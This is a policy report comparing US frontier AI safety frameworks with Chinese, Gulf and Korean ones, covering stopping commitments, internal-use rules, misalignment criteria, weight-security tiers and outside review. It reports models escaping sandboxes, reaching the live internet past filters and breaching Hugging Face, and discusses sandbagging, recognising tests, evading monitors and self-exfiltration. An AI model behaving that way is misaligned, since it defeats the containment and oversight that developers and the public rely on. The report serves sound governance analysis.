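# Provisions Found in US Frontier Safety Frameworks but Missing from Chinese, Gulf and Korean Ones

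## Frontier safety frameworks and how a missing provision is recognised

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with building a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the US developer Anthropic published the first example that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework as of December 2025. Nine of the twelve were American and none was Chinese.

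Most frameworks rest on rules of the form "if the model can do X, the company must have Y in place." OpenAI applied one in September 2026, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework, and that stronger safeguards therefore applied. Roughly, a model reaches this level when it can find unknown security flaws and write working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

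The "X" in such a rule is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists thresholds based on the computing power used in training, the estimated probability and size of a harm, and outcomes the developer wants to rule out. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk estimates would be the most direct guide, but nobody can yet produce reliable ones, so capability thresholds became the usual compromise. A framework based on unacceptable outcomes still has thresholds, and it would be a mistake to mark it down for lacking the capability thresholds used in American frameworks.

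### What the companies agreed to in Seoul

Much of the reason to expect similar safety frameworks from different countries is that sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The commitments are voluntary (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

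The signatories also agreed on what the frameworks should contain. Under the full text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it chose them, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models came. It would also describe its safeguards and the steps it would take if a model reached a threshold. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies could change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly.

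Five of the sixteen original signatories came from China, the Gulf and South Korea. G42, an AI group, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation, are both in Abu Dhabi. Samsung Electronics and Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, are South Korean. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not among the twenty.

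Freshfields lists South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but not China, as parties to the summit's ministerial statement, which set the aim of developing shared risk thresholds. Z.ai therefore made its promise without the Chinese government having joined that statement.

### The five provisions

Five provisions recur in leading US frameworks and are often missing elsewhere:

- A stopping commitment is a promise not to release a model, or not to go on developing it, if the company cannot reduce its risks enough.
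- Internal-deployment rules govern the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without a public release.
- Misalignment criteria are stated tests or thresholds for a model that deceives its developers, resists oversight or pursues aims of its own.
- Weight-security tiers are graded levels of protection against theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run and alter the model.
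- External review is assessment of a model, or of the company's compliance with its framework, by people outside the company.

The Seoul text covers these provisions very unevenly. It states the stopping commitment plainly, so a signatory whose framework omits it has fallen short of what it promised. The companies also agreed to "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", but the text does not grade these controls by capability. They committed to internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and agreed that their risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". For outside checks on the framework itself and on whether they follow it, they need only explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part. The text has no rule specific to internal use, although it calls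 for risk assessment before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. Nor does it mention deceptive models or loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, so a Korean or Emirati company that leaves out misalignment criteria departs from US practice without breaking a Seoul commitment.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models are less capable than the most advanced ones could argue that little of the text applies to it yet.

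### The documents compared

Frameworks change quickly, so any comparison has to specify which editions it uses. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind reached its fourth edition in 23 months, according to the dates in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). That edition was still the newest in late September.

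| Document | Author | Date and version | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic (US) | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic, for its own plans; the industry-wide part only recommends |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI (US) | Version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind (US parent) | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Google, with security levels worded as recommendations |
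| Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Cohere (Canada) | 2025 | Cohere |
| Frontier AI Safety Framework | G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 2025 | G42 |
| AI Safety Framework | Naver (South Korea) | First version 2024, now version 2.0 | Naver |
| On-device AI Safety Framework | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | By 2025 | Samsung |
| AI Safety Commitments | Chinese AI companies, jointly | December 2024 | The signatories, as a voluntary pledge |
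| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (China) | First version July 2025 | No company; a model for developers to adopt |
| Framework for open-weight models | Z.ai (China) | 2026 | Z.ai |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but this report counts it as American because of its parent company, and Google signed in Seoul. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Magic also have frameworks, which this report uses mainly to check whether the three leading US documents are typical.

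Cohere, in Canada, and Mistral, in France, help to separate "non-Western" from "non-American" because they are Western but not American. Cohere has its own framework. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes it among the companies that had not yet published a framework. The Technology Innovation Institute is in the same group, so G42's document is the only one representing the Gulf.

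Most of these texts are rules that a company has written for itself and can rewrite, so they bind it only in a limited sense. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls its framework voluntary and separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments. Treating every sentence in the policy as a promise would overstate the American side of the comparison.

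California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. Anthropic addresses those duties in separate compliance documents, so its best-known policy is only part of what it has to follow. The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, by contrast, makes recommendations. It may be more detailed than a company's own policy, but the inclusion of a provision does not mean that any Chinese developer has accepted it.

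### Four kinds of absence

A provision counts as present when the document states both a trigger and what the company will do once it is met. If either is missing, there are four possible reasons, and they support quite different conclusions.

The simplest kind of missing provision is one that the framework does not address at all. METR found no condition for halting either deployment or development in Cohere's framework, which concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Such silence is the strongest textual evidence of a gap, but it does not explain the gap. The company may have considered the risk and dismissed it, or never considered it.

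A document can also mention an issue without setting a criterion for it. For example, METR lists loss of control among the threats covered by Naver's first framework, but does not include Naver among the nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds. An outsider could not learn from METR's account at what point a given model would become too dangerous. This kind of absence is easy to miss because a keyword search will still find the issue mentioned.

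Some companies leave certain matters to the state. If a regulator must approve a model before the public can use it, a company has less reason to write its own rule about release. The Seoul text partly allows for this by inviting home governments to contribute to thresholds and take part in evaluations. Anthropic's separate documents for Senate Bill 53 are a partial American parallel. A state rule can stand in for a company's provision only if it covers the same risk at the same stage. A licence for public release, for instance, would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

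Finally, a provision may hardly apply to the way a developer releases its models. The clearest case is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because elaborate protection against theft makes little sense once the developer has given the weights away. Security still matters before release, since a developer that might decide against releasing a dangerous model has to be able to keep its weights secret. Open release doesn't justify leaving out stopping commitments either. A rule about when not to release arguably matters more for open-weight developers, because nobody can recall weights that others have copied, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it after finding a problem.

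One document can have several of these gaps at once, and telling them apart sometimes takes judgement. A vague sentence about "appropriate oversight" could be read as naming a matter without giving a criterion, or as not addressing the matter at all. The first, more generous reading seems right if the text identifies the specific risk, and the second if it does not.

### Clauses and practice

A framework is direct evidence of what a company has promised but only indirect evidence of what it does. All sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by early 2025, but by METR's count only ten had done so by December of that year. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a document limited to AI that runs on devices. METR's undated list shows nothing from Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation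 Institute or Zhipu. Three of the eleven Western signatories fell short, two American and one French, compared with three of the five non-Western ones.

A developer's practices can also change before its published framework does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring of the company's models and tighter security in its research environments. OpenAI was responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and to early signs of what Astra could do. The monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still rewriting its framework at the time, so anyone who read only the published version would have missed the change. A reader could likewise miss careful internal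 procedures at a Chinese or Korean developer whose public document is short.

Even a clause that a company follows may be hard to check. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. A written rule gives less assurance than its wording suggests if outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

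Publishing a provision lets employees, regulators and journalists hold a company to it. But determining what the company does requires other evidence, such as test reports, release decisions and outside reviewers' findings, and companies differ in how much of this they publish. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires public risk reports alongside the framework. If a company publishes little beyond a short framework, a missing provision could mean either that it lacks the practice or that it has not described it.

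## US commitments to stop, and rules for models used inside the company

A developer can promise to withhold a finished model from release, which still lets it keep and improve the model, or it can promise to stop training. Stopping training is more demanding but covers more risks, because an unreleased model may still do damage or be stolen. By METR's count in December 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks had a condition for halting release and eight had one for halting development. Among the American companies, Amazon and xAI had a condition only for release, and Magic and Nvidia had one only for development.

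Anthropic, Google and Meta have revised their frameworks since the editions METR used. The clauses in this table come from Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Company | What triggers a stop | What stops | Who decides | Main exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A model that can automate AI research, in two competitive situations | Release and development | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No duty to delay outside those situations |
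| OpenAI | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Release at High; development as well at Critical | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google | A listed capability level, if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Release and some internal uses; development only if security is inadequate | An "appropriate governance function", not named | The risk counts as lower if rivals' public models are as capable and less protected |
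| Meta | A model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Release at High; development as well at Critical | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | None for competitors in its table of risk thresholds |

### The clauses at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic training create a known threat, and a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Either rating delays the company only until its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership decides when they are, and can reject the advisory group's recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions.

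OpenAI added the clause about rivals in version 2, in April 2025, and AiNews called it one of the most consequential additions. OpenAI promises a rigorous check before using the clause. The company's first framework, in 2023, also linked development to test results. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute (computing power adjusted for gains in efficiency) doubled. The post welcomes setting such conditions in advance but expresses hope that OpenAI will lower the thresholds in the finished version. This is a fair concern about any stopping clause, since a very high threshold may never be reached.

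Google's framework is much stricter about release than about development. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, meaning it could contribute to severe harm without safeguards, Google releases it only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, such as help with a weapon, the framework requires this judgement "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Further development depends on how well Google protects the weights, but Google can meet that condition by matching the security other companies give to similar models, or by deciding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google could therefore keep training a model that had reached one of these levels as long as it protected the weights adequately. METR counted the previous edition among the frameworks with a condition for halting development, which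 seems generous if applied to the current edition.

Google can also consider rivals' models when it assesses a release. If a comparable public model has few safeguards, releasing Google's own model probably adds little to the existing danger. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest.

It is hard to tell whether Meta's revision weakened its promise to stop, but on balance the clause looks about as strong as before, though less blunt. Meta's earlier framework, as METR quotes it, said that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Version 2 replaces those words with a reference to a table of measures, which still allows development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". A later passage requires tested safeguards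 that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Most of the thresholds are also easier to meet, because a model need only be able to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, where before it had to "uniquely enable" one.

xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and it relies on numerical test results more heavily than most. That should make it easier for an outsider to say when a model has crossed a line. However, the passage METR quotes describes these as thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which is weaker than a promise to apply them. With no condition for halting development in METR's count, xAI had the weakest stopping commitment of the five companies at the end of 2025.

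### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause training. It wrote in its original 2023 policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

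The October 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic loosened some of the rules for when it applies. A model that could copy itself and operate independently no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically, only further testing. The company also allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three.

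Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the general commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The current version keeps a duty to delay in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It must then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
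- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The likeliest situation is probably a close race in which some competitors take few precautions, and neither duty covers it.

"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches about double its normal rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Being able to help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon would not make a model highly capable under these definitions. For that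 danger, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, but does not promise to pause.

Some restraints remain. Since April 2026 the policy has said that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and it now says the company "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning if it decides to go ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to already high risk across the industry. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, need explicit approval of the risk report from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects most of the board.

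Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company cannot control the total risk. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet and says it wants to prepare for it. It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

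The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the document. Earlier versions warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The defence conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Commenting on that post on the forum LessWrong, a reader said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

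The defence is accurate about the text but weak, because a stopping commitment matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, and the old policy turns out to have offered little assurance in that case. The new policy at least makes this explicit.

The revision is also hard to reconcile with the commitment to stop that Anthropic accepted in Seoul, which made no exception based on what competitors do. If a Korean or Emirati framework falls short of that commitment because it has no unconditional stop, Anthropic's framework falls short for the same reason.

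### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, and neither time did it simply apply a clause of its framework.

In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In response, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before resuming it. Astra was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI separately determined that it might have Critical cyber capabilities.

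OpenAI cited both developments when it announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold then, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work due to move first.

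The framework required only part of this. Its development rule applies to a model that reaches the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. Treating Astra as Critical while evidence was still coming in was a precaution consistent with the framework's purpose. Pausing work on other models went further, and OpenAI said it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

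The August changes also included a more specific stopping rule than any in the framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. They do not have to consider what competitors are doing. The rule works only if the monitors notice the problem, and they rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes is not always an accurate guide to the model's motives.

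Once OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, its framework clearly required safeguards during Astra's development. The framework did not forbid release, and OpenAI's announcement set out stronger safeguards under which it could make the model available. A Critical rating in this framework requires the company to strengthen its safeguards before it continues, but does not require it to stop altogether.

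The second pause began after an AI agent in a training run got onto the live internet on 20 September. The agent was supposed to be using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and retested the system. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026)).

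OpenAI explained this decision by referring to its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions, so OpenAI stopped. The framework arguably required stopping for a model rated Critical, because safeguards with a known gap could hardly count as sufficient. It did not clearly require OpenAI to extend the pause to all of its most capable models.

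While the pause was still on, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. If it adopts such a rule, it would have to stop training unless it could show that continuing was safe. Under its current framework, the strictest duties begin only once a model has reached a dangerous level.

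OpenAI also moved its frontier training offline and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated.

These pauses are some evidence against the view that a company in a race cannot realistically stop. OpenAI said that the security work alone had brought great cost and delays to its research, and it went ahead anyway. Z.ai has also delayed a release. But one of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and OpenAI had specific faults to fix. Anthropic's argument concerns a longer stop, where a developer cannot make its model safe and its competitors continue, and nothing in 2026 tested that.

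### Why a model can do harm before release

A capable AI agent that works inside the company, with access to its code and computers, could cause harm before it is released. Most early discussion of AI safety rules treated release as the dangerous moment, which makes more sense when the main worry is that a customer will misuse the model.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that an agent in internal use could sabotage AI research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade and coerce people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, before anyone had decided to use the model, and tests just before release would come too late to catch it. METR compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where strict precautions apply long before anyone uses the results. It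 adds that a company working in secret exposes the public to risks they do not know about and have not accepted.

In its policy, Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and alter the evidence used to judge whether they are safe. A fault introduced there might carry over into every later model.

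METR's argument, published in January 2025, was mostly about what could happen. The escape in July 2026 and the breach in September both involved models that were still in testing or training. Axios reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during tests, after the company mistakenly gave them internet access. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered any of these three incidents, though none of them shows a model pursuing a long-term plan of its own.

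### Rules for internal use

Among the large US developers, Google has the clearest requirement to review models before using them internally. For models that reach its thresholds for AI research ability or for evading oversight, its framework allows "high-risk internal deployments" only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The assessment can consider how well the safeguards work, whether the model tends to misbehave, and how widely staff will use it. Google does not require this review for models whose only danger is misuse, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to manage the risk from its own employees.

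Anthropic relies more on reporting. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report, which covers internal models if they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test. If the company finds between reports that an internal model poses risks well beyond those it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In its next report, it must also review its decisions to use such models internally and state whether those decisions still appear reasonable. Outsiders learn more from this than from most frameworks, but staff may have used a model for weeks before the public analysis appears.

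Meta says it will regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and send summaries to the relevant authorities "as appropriate". Its framework also lists internal use as a type of deployment. Read literally, its rule that a High-risk model needs tested safeguards before deployment would therefore apply to use by Meta's own staff, though the framework does not say so directly.

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

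The law also requires companies to comply with what they publish, so promises that used to be voluntary are now binding. Companies still decide much of what they promise. The law requires developers to define thresholds and describe their approach, but it does not specify when they must stop training or keep a model from their staff.

Which document a company uses to comply also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian law and European rules, covers models that the company has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally, where the risk is that a model will circumvent oversight. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Those practices may matter most for a model in training, but a court would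 probably find them hardest to enforce.

In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI on this point, saying the company should assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, not after. A later assessment can limit further damage but cannot prevent sabotage or theft that has already happened. The same objection applies to Anthropic's public reports, although Anthropic may run private checks earlier.

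OpenAI has since changed its procedure. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and introduced one review before staff start using a model and another before release. During research, the model stays in a contained environment. Once staff start using it, OpenAI shifts its emphasis to testing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring it closely. A central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

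As written, OpenAI's review of models before staff use them is what the index recommended, but OpenAI published the new procedure in a company post, and it is not part of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. How much protection the review gives will depend on whether OpenAI is willing to withhold a useful model from its own researchers when the evidence is unclear. Outsiders may learn something about this from the assessors OpenAI has agreed to embed in the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

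## US criteria for misaligned models, security of model weights and outside review

Before giving a new model to its own staff, a developer has to judge whether the model could deceive them or resist their control if it tried, and whether it has any tendency to try. Both are hard to establish because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with this problem quite differently.

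The Google and Anthropic editions compared here are still current. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* web page lists version 3.1 as the newest framework, and Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4.

### Criteria for misaligned models

Google has one level for misalignment, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when it can work out how to achieve goals well enough that it could discover relevant facts about the setting it runs in and get around basic oversight. The level applies if, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It is a Tracked Capability Level. Google introduced these levels in April 2026, below its Critical Capability Levels, for risks of significant but not severe harm.

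"Cannot rule out" sets a low threshold, and it leaves Google to show that a model falls short of the level. But Google names no test or score that would decide this. It relies on early warning evaluations that it chooses itself and on expert judgement, so an outsider could not tell from the framework whether a particular model had reached the level.

Once a model reaches a tracked level for misalignment, Google must periodically reassess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as building security systems or automating AI research. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It may also accept the risk because it thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The previous edition of the framework treated misalignment as an exploratory subject. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework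 v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts the new tracked levels among the main improvements.

Google also expects misalignment to become more dangerous as models take over AI research, and it has two Critical levels for that. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google can use its own rate of progress, as well as test results, to judge whether a model has reached either level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that models were automating parts of AI research while people remained involved, but it found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Google separately assessed Argon's alignment, looking for behaviour such as cheating and overreach.

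Meta's first framework had no loss-of-control criteria. Version 2 defines the risk as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have a large effect on the world. It focuses on the means of control that would have to fail before a disaster, rather than trying to list the possible disasters, many of which nobody could foresee. It names two failures that Meta must prevent: "Loss of ability to evaluate AI safety before deployment" and "Loss of ability to monitor AI behavior during operation".

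Of the four companies, Meta is the most specific about evidence. It starts with fairly simple tests, and a model that passes any of them moves on to harder ones.

| Danger | First test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research moves faster than safety testing | Reliably completes software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more | Completes research typical of a senior research engineer at Meta, or substantially speeds up AI progress |
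| Test results give a false picture | Changes its scores on chosen benchmarks in an exercise designed to draw this out | Recognises a test, adapts its behaviour to look compliant and consistently escapes detection |
| Monitoring fails | Carries out a second, conflicting task while doing the main one almost as well | Also identifies the monitoring system and evades or disables it without detection |

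Leading models in late 2026 would almost certainly pass the two-hour software test, so the harder tests matter most. In the tests of evasion, Meta treats a model as capable of escaping detection if it cannot rule this out with reasonable confidence. Meta also counts progress as accelerating if, across several fields, models reach the top scores on new benchmarks within six months of publication and do so on at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months. If the harder tests suggest that a model could substantially contribute to a loss of control, Meta prepares a safety case and decides whether to rate the model High or Critical.

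Meta's tests of a model's tendencies are less demanding. Its example criteria are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment. If the second score measures bad behaviour, as the upper limit implies, a model could misbehave in half of the test and still pass. Meta describes these figures as illustrative and open to revision, but they seem very lenient for a model that may be able to carry out a malicious task without visible signs.

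Meta leaves two other failures to future research because it considers the methods for assessing them too immature. In the first, people depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer review or override its decisions. In the second, a model escapes containment, perhaps by copying out its own weights or acquiring money and computing power. The second omission looks more serious since OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July 2026 and reached the live internet that September.

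Anthropic's closest equivalent, a threshold called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could, deliberately or not, commit sabotage that leaves the world with "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a global catastrophe. The same model might therefore fall within the threshold when it works on Anthropic's training systems but not when it answers customers' questions.

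Anthropic makes a written argument about risk because no test score shows that a system has crossed this threshold or that it is safe. The argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims. For example, Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. To support the claim about misalignment, it cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests.

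Anthropic's argument relies mainly on the model not being pervasively misaligned. If Anthropic had missed such misalignment, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make its alignment tests weaker evidence.

Anthropic promises little in response to this threshold beyond describing its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. Its policy also recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to follow this recommendation but does not guarantee it.

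OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the weakest criteria for misaligned models. It lists sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the AI systems that monitor the model, among its research categories. OpenAI sets no High or Critical level for these categories and promises mainly to develop better threat models and tests. The nearest category with thresholds is AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model speeds up research, not whether it deceives anyone. The framework describes possible safeguards against a misaligned model, including oversight and limits on its autonomy, but sets no level of deceptiveness that would trigger them.

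Google, Meta and Anthropic each state a trigger and a response for misalignment, so their frameworks count as having criteria, although Google's trigger is vague and Anthropic's response is mostly disclosure. OpenAI's framework mentions misalignment but sets no criterion. METR's comparison suggested the same kind of gap in Naver's first framework.

### Tiers of security for model weights

The protection a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, Nevo and colleagues proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

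| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources of such an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies and similar organisations | A hundred experienced people, a year, up to $10 million |
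| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Google uses RAND's goals for each level but not the specific measures RAND suggests, because it expects those to change. It has also added a level, 2+, for protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks, reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and staff who look for intruders around the clock.

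Google recommends level 2+ for models that reach its Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It does not go higher for weapons because the people who would gain most from the model's help probably could not carry out a level 3 theft. Google admits that state agencies might well want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but thinks automated defences could limit the damage and the harm stronger security would do to innovation is likely not justified. This argument is less convincing than the one about weapons because it depends on defenders adapting quickly enough.

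The link between threshold and tier is clearest in Google's most demanding case, where a future model is close to automating the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a comparable cost.

1. Google's early warning evaluations, or signs of acceleration in its own research, show that the model has crossed an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the Critical level.
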